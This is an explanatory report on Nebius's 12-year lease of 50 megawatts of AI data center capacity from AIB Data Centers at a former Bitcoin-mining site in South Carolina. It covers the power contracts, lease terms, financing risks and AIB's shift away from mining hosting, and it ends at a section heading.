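# The Nebius and AIB Data Centers agreement for 50 megawatts of AI computing capacity

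## Who are Nebius and AIB Data Centers, and what is being rented?

On 30 September 2026, Nebius, which rents out computing for artificial intelligence, announced a binding agreement with AIB Data Centers, a small US developer, for 50 megawatts of IT capacity, according to dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026). The capacity is to come from a former Bitcoin-mining facility in Moore, South Carolina, which AIB calls CLT1. When the companies signed, AIB had not yet rebuilt the site or found the money to do so.

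Nebius is headquartered in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq. It was Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian search company, until it sold its Russian businesses in 2024 and changed its name. Its main business is renting out computers built around Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. A news report on LexisNexis lists it among the "neoclouds", AI cloud companies that offer such hardware and cloud capacity as a service. Webull puts its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $582 million, more than five times that of a year earlier. Nvidia sells Nebius its chips and also agreed in March to invest $2 billion in the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026).

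AIB is much smaller than Nebius. Its shares trade on NYSE American, a New York exchange for smaller companies, and in the same second quarter it took in $2.9 million, about a two-hundredth of Nebius's revenue. Nearly all of this came from hosting, which meant supplying space and power for customers' Bitcoin-mining machines. AIB said in its *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026), filed seven weeks before the Nebius announcement, that it had not yet commissioned any purpose-built AI capacity or earned revenue from a long-term AI customer. It planned to build campuses of less than 150 megawatts and lease them mainly to AI cloud companies, of which Nebius is one, leaving the very largest technology firms to other developers.

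### Who supplies what, and who owns it

Four businesses stand between the power grid and a working AI model, and each of them owns a different piece of what lies between.

On 27 May 2026, an AIB subsidiary signed a 15-year agreement with a local electric utility. Blockchain Digital Infrastructure's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which AIB filed under its former name, gives the terms. The utility will sell and deliver up to 65,000 kilovolt-amperes to the campus at 34,500 volts. Computing equipment can't take that voltage directly, so someone on the site has to step it down and distribute the power. AIB owes a minimum charge of $400,000 a month, half of which it may defer until the end of 2027 or until its demand first reaches 40,000 kilovolt-amperes, whichever comes first. The developer therefore takes on a fixed cost well before any AI tenant moves in. AIB left the utility's name out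 of the filing, but its August report refers to Duke as its utility provider when explaining why its energy costs rose.

AIB provides real estate, power, cooling and network connections under long leases, and tenants bring their own computing hardware, according to Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) Registration filing summary* (2026). In June 2026 it set up a separate company for CLT1, AIB CLT1 LLC, which it expects to hold the property rights, the construction and customer contracts, and the loans. The property rights include a ground lease, under which one party rents land and owns the building it puts there, so the company that owns the data halls may not own the land under them.

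Nebius then fills the halls with its own machines and runs the cloud service that customers use to reach them. It has made similar arrangements elsewhere. In August 2026, Vantage Data Centers (2026) announced that Nebius would install Nvidia-powered equipment at Vantage's campus in Newport, Wales. Besides renting space from developers like AIB, Nebius is developing its own large campuses in Missouri and Pennsylvania, which S&P Global (2026) describes as central to its expansion.

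AI developers and other customers at the end of the chain rent the computing and own neither the chips nor the building. Reflection, an AI developer, signed a $1 billion deal in July 2026 to use Nvidia's newest chips through Nebius, according to Constantin's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). Companies with huge data centers of their own also rent computing. Under a 2025 contract worth up to $19.4 billion, Nebius provides Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, according to RCR Wireless' *Nebius, Microsoft ink AI infra agreement for up to $19.4B* (2025).

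This division of ownership also divides the risk. The owner of the chips bears the loss if newer ones make them obsolete or if the price of computing falls. The owner of the building has an asset that becomes outdated more slowly and, under the usual form of AI lease, collects a fixed monthly charge whether or not the tenant's machines are in use. That would be a large change for AIB, whose hosting income depended on whether Bitcoin mining was profitable. Its income would now depend on a single tenant. If Nebius could not find customers, AIB would lose nothing until Nebius stopped paying rent, but it would then lose the rent for the whole campus.

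### Why the contract counts megawatts

A megawatt is a unit of the rate at which equipment draws electricity. Bloomberg's report on the Nvidia investment equates 5 gigawatts with the demand of roughly 3.8 million homes. At that ratio, 50 megawatts would supply about 38,000 homes.

Data center landlords quote rent in dollars per kilowatt of reserved power per month, rather than by floor area as office landlords do, because floor area is a poor guide to how much computing a building can hold. According to AIB, a rack, the tall cabinet that holds the computers, draws roughly 5 to 15 kilowatts in older data centers, while GPU systems for AI training commonly need from 40 to well over 100. One megawatt can power a hundred racks at 10 kilowatts each but only ten at 100 kilowatts. A tenant with AI hardware would use up an older building's power and cooling long before filling its floor. The developer's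 costs also depend on power, since every additional kilowatt needs matching transformers, wiring and cooling equipment.

Power is also in short supply. AIB reports that large new users in several US regions, including Northern Virginia and parts of Texas, wait years for a grid connection. AIB has an interest in making this argument, because it offers land with a power contract. But S&P Global also described an industry-wide shortage of dedicated AI data centers, and it is hard to see why a company of Nebius's size would otherwise rent from a developer with no existing AI data center.

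The two megawatt figures for CLT1 measure different things. The 50 megawatts in the Nebius agreement are *critical IT capacity*, the electrical power available to the computing equipment. The roughly 65 megawatts in the electricity agreement are *contracted utility power*, the most that the utility has agreed to deliver to the site. The difference must power the pumps, fans, chillers and lighting, and cover the energy lost as heat when equipment converts electricity from one voltage to another.

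Dividing the 65 megawatts at AIB's CLT1 site by the 50 that Nebius took gives 1.3. This kind of ratio, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), compares the total power a data center draws with the power that reaches its computers, so 1.0 would mean that all of it reaches them. AIB seems to have used 1.3 as a planning assumption, because an earlier draft lease for part of the same site paired 26 megawatts of utility load with 20 megawatts of IT load, which gives the same ratio. In August AIB was negotiating with a single unnamed tenant for all 65 megawatts, which at that ratio would provide exactly the 50 megawatts that Nebius took.

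That leaves little spare power. At a comparable campus in Madison, North Carolina, the developer WhiteFiber has leased 40 megawatts of critical IT load to Nscale, another AI cloud company. That campus also aims for an average PUE of 1.3 or better, which implies a total draw of about 52 megawatts, and Converge Digest reports that WhiteFiber has a 99-megawatt agreement with Duke Energy to supply it. CLT1 has no comparable margin, and its average PUE understates its draw on the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling uses the most power and the total must still stay under the contracted limit.

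The electricity agreement uses kilovolt-amperes, which equal kilowatts only when voltage and current rise and fall exactly in step. Engineers measure this match as a power factor, with 1.0 as the ideal. At a power factor of 0.95, a plausible example, 65,000 kilovolt-amperes would deliver just under 62 megawatts of usable power, leaving about 12 megawatts for everything besides the computers. The design could well work within that, but "65 megawatts" is a rounded description of the limit, and AIB's engineers cannot count on having the full 15-megawatt difference.

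AIB reports about 120 megawatts of contracted utility power across two main sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Deal Anchors AIB's AI Pivot Amid $4.8 Million Quarterly Loss* (2026). The second site is in Texas, and AIB bought it in September for $17.2 million, according to The Datatech Times' *AIB Data Centers acquires Texas site to reach 120 MW contracted power* (2026). By the same measure, the campus for Nebius, CLT1, accounts for 65 of the 120 megawatts, a little over half. Contracted power may not have been delivered yet. In August, CLT1 consisted of an existing 40-megawatt facility plus 25 megawatts that the utility had newly promised, with first delivery under the new agreement targeted for 15 December 2026.

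AIB plans to split the 50 megawatts between two *data halls* of 25 megawatts each. A data hall is a room or building full of racks with its own power and cooling, so a developer can finish one and hand it over while work continues on the other. In November, AIB was targeting the fourth quarter of 2027 for the first hall and the first quarter of 2028 for the second.

### Leasing a building before it exists

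Nebius has leased data center space that is not yet built. In this kind of lease, the developer agrees to deliver space with a set capacity by a set date, and the tenant agrees to take it and pay for it over a fixed period, here an initial 12 years. Regular rent normally begins when the space is ready. Signing before construction gives the tenant a place in the queue for scarce power and lets it have the building designed around the equipment it plans to install, which matters when that equipment needs liquid cooling. The developer can show the signed lease to lenders when seeking a loan.

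Without a lease, a bank asked to finance an empty AI data center in South Carolina would have to guess whether anyone would rent it, at what price and for how long. With a signed lease, the bank can estimate the income year by year, subtract the running costs, and work out how large a debt the remainder can repay. Few lenders would finance a project of this size based only on AIB's record of hosting Bitcoin machines and the $25.5 million in cash, including restricted cash, that it had at the end of September. With the lease, the bank's decision depends in large part on whether Nebius, which owes the rent, can pay it.

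The separate company for CLT1 fits AIB's plan to use project debt, meaning a loan secured on one site and its contract and repaid from that site's income. If AIB CLT1 LLC holds the lease and the building and takes out the loan, a lender can take security over those assets without having to judge all of AIB's other plans. AIB says a typical AI lease runs for ten years or longer, with fixed monthly charges, deposits or prepayments, and some form of guarantee from the tenant's parent or an affiliate, all designed to support heavy upfront investment. If the 12-year initial lease term starts when the halls open, it will end around the turn of 2040, more than a year before the 15-year power agreement expires, so a lender need not worry about that agreement running out during the initial term.

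Borrowing rarely covers the full cost, so AIB also expects a prepayment from Nebius before the capacity enters service and plans to sell preferred equity, whose holders are repaid after lenders but before ordinary shareholders. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2.9 trillion in data center spending worldwide through 2028, about $1.5 trillion of which would have to come from external capital after the biggest technology companies have spent their own cash flow. AIB's lenders would be relying on a tenant that also borrows against its customer contracts. Nebius said in 2025 that it would fund its work for Microsoft partly with debt backed by the Microsoft contract.

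A lease does much less to reduce the risk that the building is finished late or never. An unfinished hall earns no rent, and under certain conditions Nebius may end the lease and recover money it has prepaid. A lender will therefore want to see permits, equipment orders, a credible builder and enough money from other sources to absorb the first losses. By October, AIB had signed its tenant but had not secured financing for CLT1, and it warned investors that it might not get financing on the terms it expected, according to EconoTimes' *AIB Data Centers Shows $6.56 Billion in Illustrative Contract Value* (2026).

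## What does the agreement say?

Nebius will rent 50 megawatts of critical IT capacity at CLT1, in two 25-megawatt halls, for an initial 12 years. Two five-year renewal options could extend the term to 22 years. Nebius will own the computing equipment and AIB will supply the halls. EconoTimes took the capacity, term and options from an investor presentation AIB furnished to the SEC on 20 October.

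Reports of the agreement don't include the rent or several other terms that determine how good the deal is for AIB. AIB Data Centers' *Investor Presentation* (2026) outlined a 50-megawatt lease for the whole campus in August, while AIB was still negotiating. It didn't name the tenant, which was very probably Nebius. The outline had an initial term of ten years, so the two sides changed at least one term before they signed. It is therefore a decent guide to what AIB wanted, but less reliable on the final terms.

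### Capacity, term and equipment

Because there are two halls, rent probably starts in two steps, though no report of the agreement confirms this. WhiteFiber and Nscale split their 40-megawatt lease in North Carolina into two equal phases with billing dates a month apart, according to Converge Digest. A similar clause at CLT1 would let AIB collect half the rent while its builders finished the second hall.

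Lenders will look mainly at the first 12 of the possible 22 years. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), advising on bonds backed by data center leases, writes that rating agencies give little or no value to renewals left to the tenant's discretion. It recommends an initial term long enough for the borrower to repay the debt or reduce it to an agreed final lump sum, and describes 15 years as a common initial term. With a 12-year term, AIB has less time to repay the same loan, so its yearly repayments must be larger.

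The renewal options are worth more to Nebius, assuming they belong to the tenant, as such options normally do. Nebius could decide around 2040 whether the site was still useful enough to stay. The first renewal would outlast the 15-year electricity contract, which would then continue from year to year.

It is clear who owns the computers, but less clear who owns the equipment that connects to them. Landlords of this type supply what Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* calls a "powered shell", a building with electricity, but AIB has agreed to do more. Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) investor relations material* (2026), which summarizes an investor update of 22 October, says AIB's contracts cover the building and the fit-out of the "white space", the floor where the racks stand. This generally means installing cables, cooling pipes and other connections for the racks. Nebius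 pays a charge for this work. It is unclear who owns these fittings when the lease ends, and they would be much harder to remove than servers.

Nebius owns the servers, so it could move them to another site if the lease ended early. AIB's lenders would be left with an empty building and any claims for unpaid rent.

### From letter of intent to binding contract

A letter of intent records the main terms that two parties hope to agree on. Either party can usually walk away at little cost unless the letter provides otherwise. In March, AIB, then named BlockchAIn, had already announced a non-binding letter for the same area with an unnamed "global cloud infrastructure provider" for up to 20 megawatts (BlockchAIn, 2026). Reportify's *BlockchAIn Secures 20 MW AI Data Center, Shares Take Off* put the value at more than $400 million over ten years and reported that the shares rose over 16 percent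 before the market opened.

Two months later, in a press release attached to BlockchAIn's *Form 8-K* (2026), the company described 25 megawatts as "committed" capacity on the basis of letters of intent with an AI company and a financial institution. The word overstated how firm those arrangements were, since the August talks with a single tenant for the whole campus left no capacity for either of them.

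Under a binding agreement, AIB can no longer offer the 50 megawatts to a higher bidder, and Nebius can no longer drop the project if it finds cheaper space. If either breaks the agreement, the other can claim compensation or use whatever remedies the contract provides. EconoTimes reports that after the end of September, Nebius placed the fit-out charge and a security deposit in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it on agreed terms. AIB has since received a first draw, presumably from that account.

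Before AIB can charge rent, it must obtain permits, raise the financing, secure delivery of power and equipment, and build and hand over a hall. AIB says its delivery estimates depend on these steps, but reports of the agreement don't show whether they are also conditions of the contract. If AIB can't raise the money and financing is a condition, it might be able to withdraw after returning what Nebius had paid. If financing isn't a condition, AIB would be in breach and could owe damages as well.

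The deadline is similarly unclear. According to Quartr, the escrow payment started a ten-month period for the first hall, which gives a target of August 2027. In November, AIB was aiming for the fourth quarter of 2027. If the ten months are a contractual deadline, AIB was already expecting to miss it by between six weeks and five months. More likely, they are a construction schedule and the contract sets a later date. AIB's presentation of 20 October gave the fourth quarter for both halls, two days before the update that gave August for the first. A company is unlikely to publish two different dates for one binding obligation in the same week.

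### What happens if a hall is late

AIB may have to give Nebius rent credits if there are delays, according to EconoTimes, which cites AIB's quarterly report for the period to 30 September. Nebius may also terminate the agreement under specified conditions and recover its prepayments. The EconoTimes article doesn't give a rate for the credits, a grace period, a cap or the conditions for termination.

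The following example of how the credits could work uses only assumed contract terms. It assumes rent of $170 per kilowatt per month, which falls between the average of about $167 that AIB's March letter of intent works out at and the figure of about $180 for the WhiteFiber lease, worth roughly $865 million over ten years. It also assumes that the contract requires the first hall by 1 October 2027, allows 30 days' grace, and then gives Nebius one day of free rent for each further day of delay.

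AIB would earn $4.25 million a month, or about $140,000 a day, from the hall's 25,000 kilowatts. If it handed the hall over on 30 December 2027, 90 days late, 60 of those days would fall after the grace period, so Nebius would pay no rent for its first 60 days. That credit would be worth about $8.4 million, roughly ten times AIB's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Rent would begin on 28 February 2028, five months later than AIB had planned.

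The delay also costs AIB 90 days of rent, or $12.6 million, but AIB may recover this later. If the 12 years run from the actual handover, it collects the missing three months at the end of the lease, but not if the contract fixes the end date in advance. AIB loses the credit in both cases. A harsher rate of two free days for each day of delay would double the credit to $16.8 million and push the first rent to late April.

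AIB's main equipment orders give it some protection against late delivery through liquidated damages, which are sums agreed in advance that the supplier would owe. These would help if a transformer arrived three months late, but not if a permit was delayed or a loan closed late. Such damages are also usually tied to the price of the equipment rather than the rent the buyer loses.

Nebius has good reason to insist on such terms, because it has accepted similar ones from its own customers. Microsoft can receive service credits or terminate individual portions of its contract if Nebius misses delivery schedules or fails to keep its systems running, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). If Nebius resells the CLT1 capacity on similar terms, a late data hall in South Carolina could leave it owing credits to a customer while its own machines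 sat in storage, and AIB's rent credits would cover at most part of that loss.

Termination is the more serious threat to AIB. Leases signed before construction often let the tenant leave if the building is not ready by a final deadline, set some months after the delivery date. It is not clear from the reports whether Nebius has this right, or whether it could cancel one late hall and keep the other. If it cancelled one, AIB would have half the rent to repay a loan it had probably taken out for both.

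The refund could be large. AIB's August outline called for 12 months' prepaid rent plus a deposit. At the assumed $170, a year's rent on 50 megawatts is $102 million, four times the cash AIB held at the end of September. AIB intends to spend customer prepayments on construction, so much of the money would probably be gone by the time Nebius had grounds to terminate. Nebius would then have a claim against a company with an unfinished building, and any bank that had lent against that building would normally expect to be paid first. Money still in escrow would be safer, but each draw reduces it, so the refund right protects Nebius best early in the project, when Nebius has the least to lose.

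### Who announced it

dpa-AFX attributed the 30 September announcement to Nebius and called the deal a "binding agreement". But the Chinese financial newswire Cailianshe (财联社) attributed the announcement to AIB and called the deal an agreement, without the word "binding", in *AIB Data Centers与Nebius签署协议 将在美国东南部提供50MW AI数据中心容量* (2026).

The content suggests that AIB was the source. Besides the capacity and the term, the Chinese report covers the electricity contract behind the project, the customer prepayments AIB expects, and its plan to meet most of the construction cost with debt and preferred equity. A developer has good reason to tell its shareholders these things, but a tenant has little reason to publish its landlord's financing plan. Nebius is also much better known, so a news desk could easily have put its name first. The attribution to Nebius is therefore probably a mistake, and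 "binding" is best read as AIB's assurance to its investors.

dpa-AFX also named the listed parent, Nebius Group N.V., as the company that signed. That would matter a good deal if it were exact, since the parent would then owe the rent itself. But news agencies routinely use the name of the listed company when a subsidiary has signed, so the report is weak evidence on this point.

### What remains undisclosed

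The table sets AIB's August outline beside what reports have since revealed about the signed agreement.

| Term | AIB's outline, August 2026 | Signed agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Not given | Not given |
| Annual increase | 3% or consumer price inflation | Not given |
| Money up front | 12 months' rent plus a deposit | Prepayment of unstated size; deposit and fit-out charge in escrow |
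| Parent guarantee | "Credit-backed", without details | Not given |
| Electricity | Tenant pays, under AIB's general lease terms | Not given |
| Late delivery | Not given | Rent credits; rate, grace period and cap not given |
| Termination and refund | Not given | Right exists; triggers, deadline and cap not given |

The guarantee may matter more to lenders than anything else in the table. Clifford Chance calls a parent guarantee the foundation of an investment-grade financing and advises landlords to obtain it when the tenant signs the lease. Without one, a small subsidiary of Nebius could be the only party that owes 12 years of rent, and the parent could let it fail. AIB may be borrowing in a less demanding market than Clifford Chance has in mind, but any lender will ask whether the parent guarantees the rent.

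Nebius very likely pays for the electricity, since AIB's general lease terms pass energy costs on to the tenant. AIB puts its power cost at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A campus drawing its full 65 megawatts all year would use about 570 million kilowatt-hours, at a cost of roughly $40 million. If AIB paid that out of its $102 million in rent, it would lose nearly two-fifths of its income and be exposed to every rise in the utility's rates. The August outline was also "modified net", meaning that the tenant pays some of the building's running costs, such as property tax, insurance and maintenance, on top of the rent. It is unknown which of those costs AIB kept.

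A public copy of the contract might still leave out some of these details. SEC rules allow a company to black out information that is not material and that it treats as private. When AIB filed its electricity contract in June, it removed the utility's name and the location but left the minimum monthly charge visible. AIB has a stronger motive to hide the rent at CLT1, because its managers told investors in October that they expected the next two or three leases to bring in 10 to 20 percent more. Prospective tenants who knew what Nebius pays could use that lower figure to bargain.

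## How did AIB get from Bitcoin mining to this agreement?

AIB had a powered site to offer Nebius because it had spent years supplying electricity and space to Bitcoin miners there. The hosting business was One Blockchain LLC, a private company with one 40-megawatt site in Spartanburg County, South Carolina. In 2024 One Blockchain earned $5.7 million on revenue of $22.9 million, according to BriefGlance's *BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure Reports Mixed 2025 Results Amid AI Infrastructure Push*. In 2025 its revenue fell to $18.5 million and it lost $0.8 million.

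AIB Data Centers disclosed in its August quarterly report that one customer, Blue Ridge Digital Mining, had provided more than 90 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025. Blue Ridge passed the capacity on to others and held the hosting contract with Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines. Blue Ridge and One Blockchain both belonged to VCV, an investment group that took control of One Blockchain in February 2024. One Blockchain therefore had little record of winning large customers on its own.

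### The merger with Signing Day Sports

On 27 May 2025, One Blockchain agreed to merge with Signing Day Sports, whose app helps student athletes connect with college sports programs. The two businesses were unrelated, but Signing Day Sports was listed on NYSE American.

One Blockchain needed money that its owners weren't providing. In the first half of 2025 they put in about $1.2 million and took out $1.4 million, and the company ended the year with $15,265 in cash. A listed company can raise money by selling new shares to the public whenever investors will buy them. Companies usually list through an initial public offering, which requires them to find buyers for their shares on the day they list. Merging with a company that is already listed avoids that step, though it brings in little money by itself.

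The merger brought in very little cash. Signing Day Sports had about $253,000 and owed slightly more than it owned, although it had advanced $1.33 million towards the costs of the deal. AIB valued the purchase at $18.9 million in its accounts, based on the Signing Day Sports share price, and recorded all of it as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired. In practice, One Blockchain's owners gave up a small part of their company for a listing on the exchange.

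The merger closed on 16 March 2026, almost ten months after the companies agreed to it. Signing Day Sports and BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure (2026) announced that trading under the ticker AIB would begin the next morning. One Blockchain's owners received about 88 percent of the shares, and Signing Day Sports shareholders received about 8.5 percent. The remaining 3 percent or so went to Maxim Group, the bank that advised One Blockchain. One Blockchain's former owners can receive up to 3.9 million more shares if AIB earns at least $25 million in 2026 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. AIB considered that a remote possibility at the time of the merger.

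AIB used its listing in June to sell 38.3 million new shares at $1.65 each. The sale roughly doubled the number of shares and left the June buyers with just over half the company. The stake held by One Blockchain's former owners fell to about 44 percent, if they neither bought nor sold. The June price was 71 percent below the $5.79 per AIB share implied by the merger. Signing Day Sports closed that deal at 54 cents a share, and each of its shares became about 0.093 of an AIB share.

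### Who runs AIB

Jerry Tang, AIB's chief executive, has run One Blockchain since October 2021 and was previously a managing director at the investment bank Natixis. AIB's merger filing, made under its former name, Blockchain Digital Infrastructure, lists him as chief executive of both TigerDC, which develops AI data centers, and Atlas Cloud, which provides AI cloud infrastructure. He is also a founding partner of VCV Digital. TigerDC could compete with AIB for sites, and Atlas Cloud is in the same business as the tenants AIB wants.

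AIB also deals regularly with companies connected to its owners. Tiger Cloud LLC, which held about 19.9 percent of AIB's shares in August, provides management and administrative services, including payroll. AIB paid about $865,000 for these services in the first half of 2026, up from $159,000 a year earlier, and Tiger Cloud owed AIB $1.7 million at the end of June. Three of AIB's five directors are independent under the exchange's rules, and they make up the audit committee. The other two are Tang and Daniel Nelson, the former head of Signing Day Sports.

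The finance chief, Jolienne Halisky, joined One Blockchain in August 2025. She and Tang concluded that AIB's financial controls were not effective at the end of June 2026, because too few people shared the accounting work and written procedures were inadequate. AIB has since hired finance staff and adopted rules for purchasing and capital spending. These weaknesses matter more now that AIB, which used to pay mostly a single electricity bill, is about to manage a large construction budget.

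The chief operating officer, Eyal Rozen, was a managing director of Nebius Israel until November 2024, then worked at Atlas Cloud before joining One Blockchain in January 2026. He resigned from AIB in August, about seven weeks before the Nebius announcement. He may have helped introduce the two companies, but AIB's filings don't describe any part he played in the deal.

### What became of the March letter of intent

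AIB announced its non-binding letter of intent with the unnamed cloud provider on 17 March 2026, the day its shares began trading under the new ticker. Under the letter, AIB would build the data center to the provider's requirements, according to Benzinga's *BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure Signs Letter Of Intent* (2026). A second letter, for about 5 megawatts, raised the combined advertised value of the two letters to more than $500 million, according to Quartr's *AIB Data Centers (AIB) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

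By early June, when AIB registered its share sale, the larger letter had progressed to draft leases with a global cloud provider for the same 20 megawatts of IT capacity. Neither letter went ahead in its original form once AIB began negotiating with one tenant for the whole campus.

AIB has not named the cloud provider in any of these filings, but it could have been Nebius. AIB described the August talks as "an expansion in scope" from the earlier arrangements, which would fit a customer that first wanted 20 megawatts and then asked for 50. Nebius also fits AIB's description of a global cloud infrastructure provider, but so do many other companies. AIB did not say that its "single prospective tenant" was the provider it had mentioned in the same passage, so a bigger customer could equally have replaced the first one.

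### Why hosting stopped paying

A Bitcoin miner earns new coins roughly in proportion to its share of the network's computing power, but it pays for electricity in dollars. When the price of Bitcoin falls, the same machine uses the same electricity to earn less money. If enough miners switch off, the network adjusts so that the remaining miners earn more coins, but this makes up for only part of a steep fall in price.

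Bitcoin fell from over $93,000 at the start of 2026 to about $62,000 on 5 June, a drop of one-third. If a mining machine earned 9 cents of Bitcoin per kilowatt-hour in January, it would have earned 6 cents in June with everything else unchanged. AIB charged its customers an average of 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in the second quarter. At that rate, a customer running the machine would have gone from making 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour to losing 0.3 cents.

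AIB's contracts gave its customers price reductions when Bitcoin was cheap, so AIB shared their losses. Its average charge fell from 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the second quarter of 2025 to 6.3 cents a year later. Over the same period, its average cost of electricity rose from 4.9 cents to 6.6 cents, and AIB couldn't pass the increase on. Before other costs, AIB went from earning 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to losing 0.3 cents.

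According to AIB, electricity costs rose because a drought cut the output of Duke's hydroelectric plants in 2025, and the utility bought more natural gas just as the cost of transporting it to the region jumped. AIB pays for electricity based on estimates and settles the difference once a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it received a bill for $933,620 to cover the difference for 2025.

That late bill makes the quarter look worse than the current cost of power would justify. If AIB charged all of it to the second quarter, the bill added about 2 cents to the cost of each of the 46 million kilowatt-hours AIB billed. Without it, AIB's electricity would have cost less than its customers paid. The effect was smaller if AIB had set some of the money aside earlier, as it may have done. AIB attributed the shutdown to the fall in Bitcoin, which had left its customers' mining income too low to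 support the hosting arrangements.

### From shutdown to formal closure

On 5 June 2026 AIB cut power to almost all of its hosting operation. The same day it signed the agreement to sell shares, which would soon give it money to operate without the miners. AIB intended to keep the site, and nine days earlier it had signed the new 15-year electricity contract. BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure (2026) said this contract would replace the old one on 1 October without a gap in supply.

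AIB changed its name from BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure to AIB Data Centers on 25 June. It had not yet formally closed the mining business, and in August it still had no approved plan to abandon the equipment. In September it turned the site back on for about two weeks, according to EconoTimes, which gives no reason for the restart. On 11 November, six weeks after the announcement of the Nebius agreement, the board approved winding down hosting and redeveloping the site as CLT1.

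The short restart probably accounts for nearly all of AIB's third-quarter revenue. Forty megawatts running for 14 days would use about 13.4 million kilowatt-hours. At 6.3 cents each, that comes to roughly $850,000, close to the $800,000 AIB reported.

The table shows how AIB's results changed, in millions of dollars. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which for AIB was mostly electricity.

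| Quarter | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | Gross profit, 2025 | Gross profit, 2026 | Net result, 2025 | Net result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Second | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Third | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.9 | Not given | −4.8 |

Over the first nine months of 2026, AIB lost about $8.6 million, almost exactly as much as it took in. Hosting accounted for only a small part of this, with a gross loss of about $0.8 million. Most of the rest came from overheads such as advisers, consultants and the costs of being a listed company. Selling, general and administrative expenses were $1.8 million higher in the second quarter than a year earlier and $3.2 million higher in the third. The first-quarter loss was small partly because AIB counted the $1.33 million from Signing Day Sports as a reduction in its expenses. Shutting down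 the miners therefore did little to stop the losses, which will continue until a tenant starts paying rent.

### Texas and the 570 megawatts

In August, AIB Data Centers (2026) announced 570 megawatts of "identified" capacity potential. The figure covered everything from a site with an electricity contract to places that AIB had only begun to consider. Since the spring, AIB had also raised its planned capacity from 50 to 65 megawatts at the South Carolina site and from 25 to 75 megawatts in Minnesota.

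| Site | Megawatts | Position in August 2026 | Position by mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT1, South Carolina | 65 | Electricity contract signed, lease under negotiation | Leased to Nebius |
| Texas, first phase | 15 | Early checks before a possible purchase | Bought, with electric service in place |
| Texas, expansion | 40 | Dependent on the first purchase and more power | Land bought, power contracted for later |
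| MSP-01, Minnesota | 75 | Non-binding letter and refundable deposit | No customer or utility agreement |
| CLT-02, near CLT1 | 100 | Early evaluation | No progress reported |
| DEN-01 | 200 | Early evaluation | No progress reported |
| HSV-01 | 75 | Early evaluation | No progress reported |

In August, AIB had signed for only 65 of the 570 megawatts. The Texas purchase in September raised that to 120, about a fifth of the total. AIB could not use all 120 right away, because only 55 megawatts, 40 in South Carolina and 15 in Texas, came from existing service.

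According to secwatch.observer's automated summary of the filing, *AIB Data Centers completes $17.2M Texas data center land acquisition* (2026), AIB bought two plots in Texas. It paid $8.25 million in cash for 5 acres with 15 megawatts of existing power service. The other plot, 24.4 acres, cost $8.98 million, of which AIB deferred $6 million. The smaller plot cost $1.65 million an acre and the larger one about $370,000, so at the smaller plot AIB was paying more for the power connection than for the land.

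The deferred $6 million falls due when the utility puts the equipment for the larger plot into service. The deadline in the summary is 31 December 2028, but it is unclear whether AIB must pay by then if the power hasn't arrived. AIB has backed the $6 million with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if AIB doesn't, and has given the utility another for $1.75 million to support 40 megawatts of new service. This part of the 120 megawatts is a real commitment, but the power may not arrive until after both Nebius halls are due to open.

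The Minnesota site would involve AIB's owners again, since the land belongs to a company owned by Tiger Cloud. AIB has paid a refundable $1.2 million deposit on the land. If the purchase goes ahead, AIB's other shareholders will depend on the independent directors to make sure the price is fair.

By October the list had changed. EconoTimes reports that AIB's investor presentation that month gave an illustrative contract value for four sites besides CLT1, none of which had a customer. Three had no signed utility agreement, and two of those, labelled DFW2 and GSO1, had not appeared under those names in August. The fourth is almost certainly the Texas site that AIB had just bought. If so, the four do not include DEN-01 or HSV-01, which together made up 275 of the 570 megawatts. AIB may still be considering both, but their absence after two months suggests that "identified" meant little.

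### Other miners that turned to AI

Other Bitcoin miners have tried to make the same change for similar reasons. Their sites have large power connections, which AI companies want, and mining has become a poor use of them. Like AIB, they can lose their mining income long before a converted site earns any rent.

Keel Infrastructure, formerly the miner Bitfarms, had shut down all its US mining by the time it reported second-quarter 2026 results. It lost $65 million in the quarter, and its shares fell about 10 percent after it announced lower revenue and no new data center customer, according to The Energy Mag's *Keel Falls 10% as Revenue Halves*. But it had $819 million in cash and other funds it could draw on, after borrowing $458 million through notes convertible into shares and selling $75 million of its Bitcoin.

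Hyperscale Data has kept a closer connection to Bitcoin than AIB has, and still describes its AI data center business as "anchored by Bitcoin". In September, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had invested more than $70 million in its Michigan data center and its subsidiary Alliance Cloud Services. AIB had recorded only $400,000 of construction in progress by the end of June.

AIB never had Bitcoin of its own to sell, because it hosted other people's machines and its customers kept the coins. It avoided a direct loss when the price fell, but it couldn't sell Bitcoin to raise cash, as Keel could. It reached the Nebius agreement with a single operating site, now shut down, and about one-thirtieth of Keel's available funds. Keel, which had already raised its money, was still looking for its next tenant. AIB had leased out its whole first campus but still had to find the money to build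 it.

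## What can 50 megawatts run, and what has to be built?

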